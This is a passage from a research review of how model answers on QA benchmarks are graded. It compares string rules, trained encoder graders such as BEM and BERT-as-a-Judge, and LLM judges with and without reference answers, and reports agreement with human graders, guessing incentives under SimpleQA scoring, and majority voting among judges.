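The training labels came from Nemotron-Super-v1.5, the much larger model that also supplied the true labels in the study of string rules. The researchers gave Nemotron the question, the reference and the candidate, and told it to compare meaning without using outside knowledge. They then trained the encoder on about one million labelled triplets from seven tasks, which took about 20 GPU hours. Eleven people checked a sample of the labels and agreed with 97.5% of them. Of the 80 disagreements, a third involved answers that could reasonably be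 marked either way. The humans had misread 19%, and Nemotron had misread 17%.

The table gives the percentage of answers on which each grader agreed with Nemotron's labels. Qwen 3 14B and Gemma 3 12B are general language models used as judges and are about 60 to 70 times the encoder's size.

| Task | In the encoder's training data? | String rules | Qwen 3 14B | Gemma 3 12B | BERT-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
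| HotpotQA | yes | 75.6 | 86.3 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| SQuAD-v2 | yes | 72.3 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 89.3 |
| MMLU | yes | 88.1 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 98.5 |
| MATH | yes | 73.3 | 93.6 | 94.1 | 93.7 |
| CoQA | no | 67.0 | 80.9 | 90.0 | 88.2 |
| DROP | no | 77.0 | 89.5 | 92.5 | 88.2 |
| TruthfulQA | no | 92.5 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 98.6 |
| ASDiv | no | 89.2 | 97.8 | 96.3 | 95.1 |

The encoder beats the string rules on every task here, by as much as 21 points. The comparison with the larger judges is closer. The encoder comes first on HotpotQA and SQuAD-v2, whose training questions were in its training data. On CoQA and DROP, which also ask questions about a passage but weren't in that data, Gemma beats it. A 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, trained on the same triplets as the encoder, also beats it there, scoring 89.8% on CoQA and 90.5% on DROP, up from 75.2% and 69.3% before that training. Much of the benefit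 therefore seems to come from the labelled examples, which a small generative model can also learn from.

The study also included BLEURT, an older trained metric, but its poor scores are little use as a comparison. It scored 29.0% on HotpotQA, where 71.0% of the answers were correct, so rejecting every answer would have scored the same. With the cut-off at 0.5, BLEURT apparently rejected almost every answer.

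### Grading the grader with its teacher's labels

The table's comparison may be biased toward the encoder, because Nemotron labelled both the training data and the test data. An encoder that had learned Nemotron's mistakes would get credit for repeating them, an advantage the other judges did not have.

The human check limits how much this can matter. If the labels agree with people on a share ρ of the answers, a grader's accuracy against people can differ from its accuracy against the labels by at most 1 − ρ. On SQuAD-v2, where ρ is 0.971, the encoder would still agree with people on 86.4% of answers even if it copied all of Nemotron's mistakes, and Gemma could reach at most 84.0%. On HotpotQA, where ρ is 0.967, the encoder's lead over string rules is too large to be an artefact of the labels, but its 1.2-point lead over Gemma could be one. These limits are approximate because the human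 check covered only about 200 answers per task on average.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues offer a correction instead of a bound. With A_S for accuracy against the labels, they estimate accuracy against people as

A_H = (2ρ − 1) × A_S + (1 − ρ)

This gives 87.0% for the encoder on SQuAD-v2. The formula assumes that the encoder is no more likely to agree with Nemotron when Nemotron is wrong than when it is right. They report that their data fit this assumption, though the objection is to this assumption. Whether it holds makes little difference here, because the worst case is only 0.6 points lower.

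Other tasks may not have labels this good. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) trained a similar encoder to judge whether chatbots had given unsafe answers. On held-out data, the encoder beat several much larger judges but not the strongest ones. The judges' agreement was only 0.232 on Fleiss' κ, a version of κ for more than two graders, and the researchers concluded that noisy labels had held the encoder back.

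### From extracted phrases to whole sentences

One problem with BEM is that its training candidates were all phrases copied from a Wikipedia passage, whereas a chat model writes sentences and may add details from memory. Bulian and colleagues found that BEM agreed with their own judgement on 87% of 300 answers to NQ-open questions, but the system that produced those answers also copied them from passages. In their small experiment with generated answers, BEM usually accepted more specific ones, such as a fuller date, even though the extra detail could be invented.

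Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, ran a larger test with 3,000 answers collected from five chat models to questions from five datasets. Three people judged each answer. BEM agreed with the majority on 82.3% of the answers, just behind GPT-4o at 83.6%. BEM did best on SQuAD, the source of its training data. But a program that accepted every answer would have scored about 73%, because roughly that share of the answers were correct. Balamurali and Cheng therefore prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for a grader whose verdicts are unrelated to the human ones and 1 for perfect agreement. On this measure, BEM scored 0.555 and GPT-4o 0.641.

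Their own grader did slightly better than both, with 84.5% agreement and a coefficient of 0.660, and its main component was not trained on graded answers. That component is a natural language inference model, which judges whether one text implies another. Here it estimates the probability that the candidate implies the reference, and a logistic regression combines this probability with the result of the containment rule. Implication is asymmetric, as answer equivalence requires, so a fuller answer can pass. But a candidate that gives the reference and adds a false detail still implies the reference, so the method tests only the first half of Bulian and colleagues' definition.

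GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage because it had to reply with a single digit. Llama 3.1 8B had the same restriction, and its verdicts were almost unrelated to the human ones. The result shows that a small grader can match a 2024 chat model limited to single-digit replies. The general judges in Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' study had at most about 33 billion parameters, so neither study compares small graders with today's strongest models.

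### Cost, fixed weights and new models

Advocates of small graders can concede a few points of accuracy and still have a good case. Li and colleagues measured what it takes to grade 10,000 answers. (RoBERTa and Prometheus 2, an open model tuned for evaluation, ran on a GPU.)

| Grader | Time | Disk space | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 3 seconds | none | none |
| PEDANTS | 1 minute | 5 MB | none |
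| RoBERTa matcher | 5 minutes | 499 MB | none |
| Prometheus 2 | 19 hours | 12 GB | none |
| GPT-4 | 2 hours 20 minutes | unknown | $120 |

BERT-as-a-Judge takes about 0.2 seconds per answer on an Apple M1 laptop processor, or a little over half an hour for 10,000 answers. Using GPT-4 to grade three models during three training passes over 10,000 questions would have taken 21 hours and cost about $1,000 at 2024 prices. Spending more doesn't guarantee better grades. Prometheus 2, for example, sometimes marked "No." wrong when the reference was "No".

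A downloaded classifier is also as repeatable as a string rule, because its weights stay the same. By contrast, Li and colleagues point out that a company can change the model behind an online service.

A fixed grader is only useful if it works on models created after it was trained. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested this by leaving whole model families out of the training data. For the twelve models involved, the grader's accuracy on passage questions fell by less than one point on average and by three points at most. On multiple-choice questions, the largest drop was 0.7 points.

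Changing the answer format lowered scores more. An encoder trained on responses ending in "Final answer:" scored 84.3% on passage questions when models could answer in any form. Training on free-form answers raised the score to 91.6%.

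## The case for a language model that sees the reference answer

BEM and the graders that followed it learn what counts as a match from labelled examples, so a researcher who wants a stricter or looser standard has to train a new grader. A general language model follows written instructions, so the researcher can change the standard by editing a sentence. In answer matching, the model's verdict should depend only on whether the candidate agrees with the reference, although *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studies judges whose own knowledge interferes with this comparison.

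### From a reply to a verdict

Researchers first have to decide how much of the reply the judge will see. Chandak and colleagues let models reason freely, tell them to put the final answer between tags, and give the judge only the text inside the tags. Wei and colleagues pass on the whole reply, which avoids extraction failures but may leave the judge to find the answer among several other statements. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026), which tests what models know about English and Kiswahili, deletes the model's reasoning and sends the rest, so that the judge doesn't have to find a one-word answer in a long chain of thought.

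The prompt that Chandak and colleagues wrote amounts to this:

1. Decide whether the response matches the reference answer. Do not assess whether it is correct.
2. A match must have at least as much information as the reference. It may be more specific, use other words or add further correct answers.
3. A number matches if it differs from the reference by less than 1% of the average of the two.
4. Here are the question, the reference and the response. (The researchers can also include the wrong options from the multiple-choice version of the question.)
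5. Think step by step, then give 1 for a match or 0 for no match, inside tags.

A short program reads the digit. The researchers set the judge's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero so that its verdicts vary as little as possible.

One SimpleQA question asks how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The reference answer is 200. A model answered that she could classify three a minute, or 180 an hour. The unit is right, so the verdict depends on the rule for numbers. The difference of 20 divided by the average of 190 gives an error of 10.5%, so the judge should return 0. A person might hesitate, because 200 an hour is 3.3 a minute and the model may have rounded.

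If a question has several references, the prompt must also make clear whether they are alternatives or parts of one answer. A model that gives only "Malia" when asked for the names of Barack Obama's children has missed half the answer. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wanted any one answer to be enough, so they rewrote questions with lists of answers into ones like "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." GPT-5 then graded the replies, with either faction counting as correct. Lelièvre and colleagues also store a list of accepted answers, but they tell their judges to overlook only differences in capitals, hyphens and spacing, and never to accept a synonym. A language model given such strict instructions does little more than exact match.

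### Why "not attempted" needs its own label

Wei and colleagues grade SimpleQA answers with three labels. In their example, the question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst.

| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The reply contains the whole reference and contradicts none of it | "Wout Weghorst" |
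| Incorrect | The reply contradicts the reference, even tentatively | "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" |
| Not attempted | The reply lacks the full reference but contradicts none of it | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

A grader with only two labels would treat "I don't know" and the wrong answer "Virgil van Dijk" as the same failure, though only the wrong answer could mislead anyone. It would also hide large differences between models. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on 1,000 cleaned-up SimpleQA questions. The table gives percentages for two of them. Its last column shows wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model did not answer correctly.

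| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 28.3 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8 | 69.1 | 3.1 | 28.2 | 96 |

On plain accuracy, Gemini wins by almost nine points. But more than half of Claude's attempts were right, compared with 29% of Gemini's. The F-score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempts that were correct. With c correct, i incorrect and n unattempted answers, it is

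F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

An incorrect answer therefore counts twice as much in the denominator as an unattempted one. This only weakly deters guessing. Wei and colleagues prove that a guess raises the expected F-score if it has more than an even chance of being right, but the actual threshold is lower. If the denominator is D, a guess that is right with probability p changes the expected score from 2c/D to (2c + 2p)/(D + 1). This is an improvement whenever p exceeds c/D, which is half the current F-score. For both models in the table, a guess with a 15% chance of being right raises the expected score.

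Wei and colleagues suggest an alternative that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no attempt and −w for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above w/(1 + w), which is 90% when w is 9. The main index in *AA-Omniscience* also scores a wrong guess below no attempt.

That benchmark separately reports a "hallucination rate", the share of replies not graded correct that are wrong answers. The rate depends heavily on how the grader distinguishes a wrong answer from no attempt. Suppose a model fails to answer 100 questions correctly, and the grader labels 60 of those replies "incorrect" and 40 "not attempted", giving a rate of 60%. If the grader instead labeled ten of those 40 replies "incorrect", the rate would rise to 70% while the model's accuracy stayed the same.

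The line between "incorrect" and "not attempted" is not always clear. If the question is when Obama was born, the reply "1961" is "not attempted" by Wei and colleagues' definition, because it is incomplete but contradicts nothing. Yet their prompt lists the bare reply "Malia" as incorrect, and counts it as "not attempted" only if the reply admits to not knowing the other name. Another of their rules excuses a reply for omitting details that the question did not ask for, so a judge that interprets "when" as meaning only the year could mark "1961" correct. The shorter prompt in *Cortex* (2026) classes incomplete answers as incorrect and reserves the third label for refusals, admissions of ignorance and replies too vague to make a factual claim. Hallucination rates are therefore hard to compare unless the replies were graded with the same prompt.

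### How SimpleQA Verified revised the grader

The original SimpleQA grader was already good on ordinary replies. Wei and colleagues read 100 replies from each of its three labels and disagreed with the grader on two of the 300. They also had a person answer 1,000 of the questions. The grader marked 56 of those answers wrong, but 15 of the 56 were right, which suggests it rejected about 1.6% of correct answers. They did not recheck the 944 answers it accepted, so this test couldn't reveal false acceptances.

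To find replies that were hard for the grader, Haas and colleagues ran it ten times on each reply at a high temperature and read those on which its verdicts varied most. Some gave the right answer and added extra facts or corrected the question. Others gave an approximate number, said that the information did not exist, or avoided answering without quite refusing.

The largest change was to the grading of numbers. The old prompt required a number to be right to the last significant figure of the reference, which is ambiguous for the 180 stars. If 200 has one significant figure, 180 rounds to it and is correct, but if 200 has three, 180 is wrong. Haas and colleagues wrote an acceptable range into each numerical reference. Small counts, up to about 50, must be exact. Most quantities between 51 and 10,000 may be off by about 1%, and larger ones by about 5%. Cannon's range would be 198 to 202,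 so 180 would be wrong. When the reference for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 was 8,282, the reply "8,333" was graded incorrect before the change and correct after it. Adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

The ranges can be too generous. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the new reference accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, so a model that answers "2.1 million" gets full credit.

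Haas and colleagues also told the judge to grade only the part of the reply that answers the question, and they changed the rule for hedging to keep models from gaining by listing guesses. A reply that names several candidates now has to settle on one, which the judge grades. If it never settles, the judge labels it "not attempted". Wei and colleagues' prompt had classed such a list as incorrect, which lowers the F-score more and counts as a hallucination. The new written rule therefore penalizes listing guesses less, even if the judge now treats such lists more consistently.

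### Matching, verifying and generating

Chandak and colleagues explain why a reference is useful by separating three tasks. As before, Q is the question, R is the response, a is the reference and A_Q is the set of correct answers.

- Generating: given Q, produce any member of A_Q.
- Verifying: given Q and R, decide whether R belongs to A_Q.
- Matching: given Q, R and a, decide whether R and a mean the same thing as answers to Q.

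A reference-free judge has to verify the response. If the question has only one correct answer, apart from rewordings, anyone who can produce that answer and match the response against it can also verify the response. Finding the answer with only the ability to verify is much harder, because it means trying one string after another until one passes. The expected number of tries is the number of possible strings divided by the number of correct ones.

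This shows that a judge can verify an answer by solving the question, but not that it has to. For a factual question, though, a judge without documents has few alternatives. If the question asks when Obama was born, nothing in the wording of "August 4, 1961" makes it look truer than "August 14, 1961", so the judge must either recall the date or recognize it. Recognition is often easier than recall, so a judge may verify some answers that it could not have produced. A judge that is given the reference answer only has to tell that 4 and 14 are different numbers.

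Chandak and colleagues found that models verify answers about as accurately as they generate them on two benchmarks, and that smaller models are worse at verifying. Their test of verification was strict, since a model had to judge every option of a multiple-choice question correctly. On maths problems, giving DeepSeek V3 the reference answer raised its agreement with the true labels from a π of 0.72 to 0.98.

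### A judge that knows the answer some of the time

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, turn this argument into a formula. They are interested in judges that decide whether to keep a change to an AI agent's written instructions, but the formula covers any question with a single answer that a judge grades without a reference, a rubric or outside evidence. They assume that

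1. the judge works out its own answer, which is correct with probability c, its competence;
2. if its answer is wrong, it is equally likely to be any of the k − 1 wrong answers, where k is the number of possible answers; and
3. it accepts the candidate if, and only if, the candidate equals its own answer.

The judge accepts a correct candidate exactly when its own answer is correct, which has probability c. To accept a wrong candidate, it must be wrong itself, with probability 1 − c, and must also have chosen the same wrong answer, with probability 1/(k − 1). The acceptance rates are therefore

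correct candidates: c

wrong candidates: (1 − c) / (k − 1)

and the judge's balanced accuracy is

½ × [1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)]

A judge that answers 60% of four-option questions correctly accepts 60% of correct candidates and 0.4/3, or 13.3%, of wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.73. It would give a model with a true accuracy of 80% a score of 50.7% and one with 70% a score of 46.0%, shrinking a ten-point gap to less than five. If the judge's accuracy c falls to 1/k, the level of random guessing among k options, it accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

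For free-form answers, k is very large, and two independent mistakes almost never match. The judge then accepts hardly any wrong answers, so almost all its errors are false rejections, and its balanced accuracy approaches (1 + c)/2, or 0.80 in the example.

Real judges without references tend to make the opposite mistake, accepting wrong answers, partly because a judge and the model it grades may share misconceptions if they were trained on similar text. Chen and colleagues account for this with ρ, the probability that the judge's own answer matches a wrong candidate. Balanced accuracy becomes (1 + c − ρ)/2, so the judge is no better than chance once ρ reaches c.

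Their third assumption may also be wrong. Suppose the judge can answer 60% of the questions and accepts any answer to the rest. It then accepts every correct answer and 40% of the wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy is still 0.80, but it would score the 80% model at 88%, whereas the strict judge would score it at 48%. A judge's competence limits how well it can separate right answers from wrong ones, but does not determine whether its scores are too high or too low.

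Chen and colleagues tested the formula by having two Claude models, Sonnet and Haiku, answer the questions and then grade answers from Haiku. They treat the formula's prediction as an upper limit because noise and shared errors can only lower the result.

| Questions | Judge | Own accuracy | Predicted limit | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research maths, five options | Sonnet | 26.7% | 0.542 | 0.489 |
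| Factual, free answers | Sonnet | 56.7% | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Factual, free answers | Haiku | 63.3% | 0.817 | 0.634 |
| Graduate science, four options | Sonnet | 62.6% | 0.751 | 0.735 |
| Graduate science, four options | Haiku | 54.0% | 0.694 | 0.794 |

The measured value is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, which equals balanced accuracy when the judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts. In the maths and factual rows, the researchers compared right and wrong answers to the same question. Otherwise a judge could do well just by giving high scores on easy questions, where most answers are right. They could not do this for the science questions, which may be why Haiku exceeds its limit there.

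The maths result supports the theory best, since Sonnet was barely better than guessing at the questions and no better than guessing at grading the answers. The factual results support it less clearly. Haiku answered more questions correctly than Sonnet but was clearly the worse judge, perhaps because it was grading its own answers and was prone to the same mistakes. Competence alone is therefore a poor guide to choosing between two judges. A judge's published accuracy can also be a poor estimate of c. Sonnet's accuracy on the science questions was 84.0% if the researchers ignored the runs in which it ran out of space before answering, and 62.6% if they counted those runs as failures.

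In this model, a reference answer raises c to 1. The judge no longer has to solve the question, so it can only make mistakes in comparing the two answers.

### What happens without the reference

The most direct evidence comes from studies that change only what the judge can see. Krumdick and colleagues (2025), cited by Chandak and colleagues, compared judges on business and finance questions and found that small models with a reference answer graded better than larger models without one. One would expect this if a judge needs to know the subject to verify an answer but mostly needs to read well to match it against a reference. Writing or buying a reference once may therefore improve a benchmark more than paying for a bigger judge on every run.

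In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) first tested how much the judge itself knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt included the reference and where it appeared. They worked in three languages. As the title indicates, judges can be too lenient without the reference. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, in *SAGE*, likewise write that judges without outside information systematically accept wrong answers and invent reasons for doing so, and that they do much worse on questions beyond their training data. In Chandak and colleagues' study, more than 80% of the strongest reference-free judges' errors were false acceptances.

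Ahmed, Sahai and Leong found an even more extreme pattern in *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, where 14 language models assessed one another's feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The judges recognized more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. At rates of 96% and 25%, a true ten-point gap in accuracy between two models would appear as about two points. Feedback on code is longer and harder to check than a date or a name, so these rates probably overstate the problem for short answers.

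False acceptance is a particularly troublesome error because it is hard to notice. Developers will look into the grades when a model loses points for correct answers, but few people investigate a score that seems high.

### When checking is easier than matching

A reference does not always make grading easier. Suppose the task is to draw a network of points and lines in which the shortest route from A to D has exactly three steps. Infinitely many networks meet this condition. A judge with one reference network would have to decide whether the candidate has the same structure, which is difficult for large networks, and a mismatch would not show that the candidate is wrong. A checker without a reference can use a standard algorithm to find the length of the shortest route. Chandak and colleagues raise this case against their own method and conclude that the better approach depends on the task.

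Checking is attractive here because many answers are correct and a quick test can check one without solving the task. The simplest example is asking for any odd number, since the checker only needs to look at the last digit. Chen and colleagues exclude such cases from their model for the same reason, and mention checks of units or of a single step in a proof.

Some factual questions have too many correct answers to list, such as Goloburda and colleagues' example of naming an animal that lives in the desert. A judge with general knowledge would probably make fewer errors on this question than one that compared each reply with "camel". But it would again be relying on its own knowledge, and it would be unreliable on obscure species. Most benchmark questions avoid this problem because benchmark writers chose questions with one answer. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that two people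 considered specific and uniquely answerable, and they say their results do not apply to the rest.

### Voting among several judges

Even with a reference, judges make mistakes, and an obvious remedy is to ask several and take the majority verdict. If three judges each err on 10% of answers, independently of one another, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them err:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

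If three judges each misgrade 10% of answers and their errors are independent, a majority vote misgrades 2.8%. But if half of each judge's errors are on answers that all three misgrade, the majority is wrong on about 5.8% of answers, and adding more judges that misgrade those same answers can't bring the rate below 5%.

Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, gave Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B the reference answers and had them vote on answers to 100 questions from each of three datasets. The vote usually agreed with humans better than a single judge did. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the panel's accuracy score for each model was within three points of the human score. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions and has longer answers, the panel gave Llama 48% and the humans gave it 55%. The panel's score was no higher than the human score in all nine comparisons,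 so with these references its errors lowered scores on balance.

A version that needs fewer model calls uses the third judge only when the first two disagree. The final verdict is the same as in a full vote, because two matching votes already make a majority. In *DAFE*, Badshah and Sajjad (2025) tested this with the same three models, using GPT-3.5 to break ties, on four models' answers to questions from four datasets. In all 16 combinations of model and dataset, the panel's Cohen's κ with the human majority was 0.01 to 0.14 higher than that of the best of five single judges. The gains were largest on TriviaQA, where single judges did worst. For Llama's answers there, κ was 0.55 for the best single judge and 0.68 for the panel.

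Voting can correct fewer verdicts when the judges are newer. Lelièvre and colleagues used one judge each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three agreed on 97.0% of short answers in the Kiswahili test and 92.1% in the English one, so voting could change a single judge's verdict on at most 3% of the Kiswahili answers and 8% of the English ones.

Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. While developing the benchmark, Lelièvre and colleagues noticed that many models kept giving the same valid synonym, which was missing from the list of accepted answers. Judges that follow the strict prompt would all wrongly reject that synonym. The researchers could see the problem because each judge also explains its verdict.

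Majority voting can make a shared bias worse. The judges in Ahmed and colleagues' study accepted more than 75% of incorrect feedback. If three judges each accepted a wrong answer 75% of the time, independently, the majority would accept it 84% of the time. Voting helps only with errors that each judge makes less than half the time. Showing judges the reference answer does more than adding votes to keep false acceptances below half.

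## How closely each grader agrees with human graders

Researchers test a grader against labels from people who either compared the candidate answer with the reference answer or looked up the facts.

A human grader who follows the reference and one who checks the facts can give opposite labels to the same answer. One question in EVOUNA asks where the greasers, a gang in the novel *The Outsiders*, live, and the reference is "Tulsa, Oklahoma". GPT-3.5 answered that they live in a poor part of town called the East Side. The human graders, who had to follow the reference, marked this wrong, but someone who checked the novel would probably have passed it.

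Kamalloo and colleagues had people look up the facts. Other studies had people compare answers with the references. These include *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), which introduced EVOUNA, the study by Thakur and colleagues, and *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026). The difference affects how good a grader looks, because if the reference is wrong or incomplete, a grader that compares answers perfectly will still disagree with people who looked up the facts.

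### Twelve systems, with the facts looked up

Kamalloo and colleagues studied how the older graders performed once systems began to answer in sentences, though the models they tested are long out of date. Two of the researchers judged 1,490 different answers that 12 systems gave to 301 questions. They could use a search engine, and they didn't know which system had produced an answer or whether it was a reference answer. They disagreed on 202 answers (13.6%), mostly to questions that were ambiguous, asked for a list or had answers that change over time. A third person settled the disagreements.

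Ten of the systems searched Wikipedia and gave a short answer. The other two used InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions, to answer from memory. One had 64 sample questions and answers in its prompt, and the other had none. The automatic graders were exact match, token F1, BEM and a model judge (also InstructGPT) that saw the reference answer. The table gives the scores of four systems in percent. FiD-KD and DPR are two of the search systems.

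| Answering system | Exact match | Token F1 | BEM | Model judge | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6 | 27.5 | 63.5 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 50.5 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 61.2 | 65.8 | 70.4 | 73.1 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 52.5 | 55.1 | 58.8 |

Exact match ranked InstructGPT without examples last, more than 20 points behind the next system, but humans accepted 71.4% of its answers. Humans ranked the version with examples first among the 12 systems, but none of the automatic graders did. BEM and the model judge scored the version without examples higher than the version with them, by four and nine points respectively.

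Kamalloo and colleagues compare the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of system pairs that the grader puts in the same order as the humans do, minus the share it puts in the opposite order, adjusted for ties. A value of 1 means the grader's ranking matches the humans', and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated. The last column below leaves out both versions of InstructGPT and is calculated from the published scores.

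| Grader | τ with humans, all 12 systems | τ without InstructGPT (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| Token F1 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| BEM | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Model judge | 0.75 | 0.92 |

Most of the misordering therefore involved the two InstructGPT versions. BEM and the model judge ranked the ten search systems almost as the human graders did, and even token F1 came fairly close.

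The model judge overrated the version of InstructGPT prompted without examples because it accepted long, false answers. Humans marked 86 of that version's answers wrong, and 47 of these contained claims that no source supported. The judge accepted 30 of the 47, which alone added ten points to InstructGPT's score. BEM accepted 18, and GPT-4, which the researchers also tried as a judge, accepted nine.

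Of the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected, BEM still rejected 217, the InstructGPT judge 149 and GPT-4 137, so GPT-4 was only slightly better than the InstructGPT judge. These false rejections remained partly because the human labels were based on the facts, even when the reference answer was wrong. All three automated graders did little better than exact match on ambiguous questions and questions with wrong references.

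The researchers repeated the test with seven of the systems on CuratedTREC, an older set of 444 questions whose references are search patterns that allow for variations in wording. Pattern matching gave scores that averaged 9.9 points below those from human graders, compared with 24 points below for exact match on the first set. It ranked the systems in the same order as the human graders did, except that it swapped the two versions of InstructGPT. This suggests that more flexible references can fix much of what is wrong with string rules, although the two sets also differ in other ways.

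### Five systems, with the reference as the standard

EVOUNA is much larger. Wang and colleagues collected answers from five systems to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA. One system, DPR + FiD, searched Wikipedia, and its answers averaged about five tokens. The others were GPT-3.5, ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT with GPT-4, and Bing Chat, which searched the web and gave answers averaging about 50 tokens.

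The researchers dropped questions whose answers change over time, along with references that were malformed or obviously didn't answer the question. They kept references that were merely false and graded answers against them. The human graders ignored mistakes in any explanation that came with an answer.

The automatic graders were a string rule (exact match for DPR + FiD and containment for the rest), BERTScore and GPT-3.5 as a judge. BERTScore turns the words of two texts into vectors and measures how similar the vectors are, and the researchers counted a score of at least 0.5 as a pass. The table gives each grader's percent agreement with the human labels on Natural Questions. The last row comes from a second person who labelled a sample.

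| Grader | DPR + FiD | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | ChatGPT (GPT-4) | Bing Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String rule | 89.7 | 84.8 | 80.3 | 82.5 | 82.3 |
| BERTScore | 75.1 | 69.5 | 72.8 | 76.0 | 67.5 |
| GPT-3.5 judge | 93.6 | 84.1 | 82.2 | 80.9 | 69.5 |
| Second person | 96.3 | 96.8 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 95.5 |

The model judge did best on the short answers from DPR + FiD and worst on Bing Chat's long ones, where it rejected 35% of the answers that humans had accepted. As a result, it scored Bing Chat at 54.1% and ranked it last of the five, while humans scored it at 79.9% and ranked it first. Containment also scored Bing Chat too low, at 65.4%, but still ranked it first.

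Answer length seems to be the main cause. Across all the systems, the judge agreed with humans on 90% of answers of up to 35 tokens, 71% of those between 36 and 70, and 40% of the longest. Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict raised agreement on Bing Chat's answers from 69.5% to 80.4%, but lowered it on DPR + FiD's from 93.6% to 90.2%. Asking for the verdict first and a reason afterwards lowered agreement for every system.

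On Natural Questions, the graders also differed in how often they wrongly accepted answers, though they wrongly rejected answers at similar rates. The string rule wrongly accepted 1.1% of all answers and wrongly rejected 14.7%. The judge wrongly accepted 3.3% and wrongly rejected 14.3%, while BERTScore wrongly accepted 14.8% and wrongly rejected 14.0%. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are, so a correct answer with a long explanation can score lower than a wrong answer of the same length as the reference.

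Some of the judge's mistakes are hard to explain. For a question about the first chief minister of West Bengal, the reference was "Prafulla Chandra Ghosh", but the judge accepted "Dr. Bidhan Chandra Roy", possibly because it relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference.

On TriviaQA, the string rule ranked the five systems in the same order as the human graders did. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' conclusion that no automatic grader matched the human ranking. On Natural Questions, the string rule reversed only one pair, DPR + FiD and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), and the researchers had graded those two systems by different string rules.

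### Thirteen graders on TriviaQA

Thakur and colleagues chose TriviaQA because people rarely disagree about its answers, so most disagreements between a judge and a person should be the judge's errors. Three people labelled 1,200 answers, and their agreement with the majority averaged a π of 0.96. One person then labelled each remaining answer. The full test compared thirteen graders (eleven language models, exact match and containment) on nine models' answers to 400 questions.

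The table covers some of the graders. The rank correlation is Spearman's ρ, which compares each model's position in two rankings and equals 1 if the rankings are identical. The last two columns give the scores that two of the nine models received.

| Grader | π with humans | Rank correlation | Llama 2 70B (base) | Llama 2 7B (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.96 | – | 83.75 | 56.00 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.88 | 0.93 | 86.50 | 57.00 |
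| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.98 | 82.50 | 54.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.98 | 90.50 | 69.00 |
| Containment | 0.64 | 0.99 | 68.00 | 39.00 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.47 | 0.94 | 92.00 | 80.50 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.26 | 0.71 | 91.25 | 58.50 |

Even the best judges, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, were about 0.08 short of human agreement on what should be an easy task. Their scores were usually within five points of the human ones, but Llama 3.1 70B accepted 64.75% of the answers from the 13B chat version of Llama 2, while humans accepted 56.5%.

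Containment rejected many correct answers from every model, so its π is only 0.64 but its rank correlation is 0.99. It scored the models 10 to 22 points too low, but put only one pair in the wrong order, and humans had scored those two about four points apart.

This is good evidence that a simple rule can rank models, but these models were fairly easy to rank because their human scores ranged widely, from 56.0 to 91.5. Containment did less well at measuring the gaps between models. GPT-4 Turbo beat the base version of Llama 2 70B by 7.75 points in the human labels but by only two under containment. Containment could easily have misranked a third model slightly better than Llama 2 70B.

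Exact match was much less reliable than containment, with a rank correlation of 0.67. It accepted one of the 400 answers from the 13B chat model, presumably because that model added extra words to its answers. Containment accepted 46.25% of the same answers.

### Do judges accept answers when in doubt?

Thakur and colleagues estimate leniency with a simple model of a judge. With probability P_c, the judge applies the grading standard and gives the right verdict. Otherwise it ignores the answer's correctness and says "correct" with probability P₊. A judge with a P₊ above 0.5 therefore leans toward accepting. The acceptance rates are

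correct answers: P_c + (1 − P_c) P₊

wrong answers: (1 − P_c) P₊

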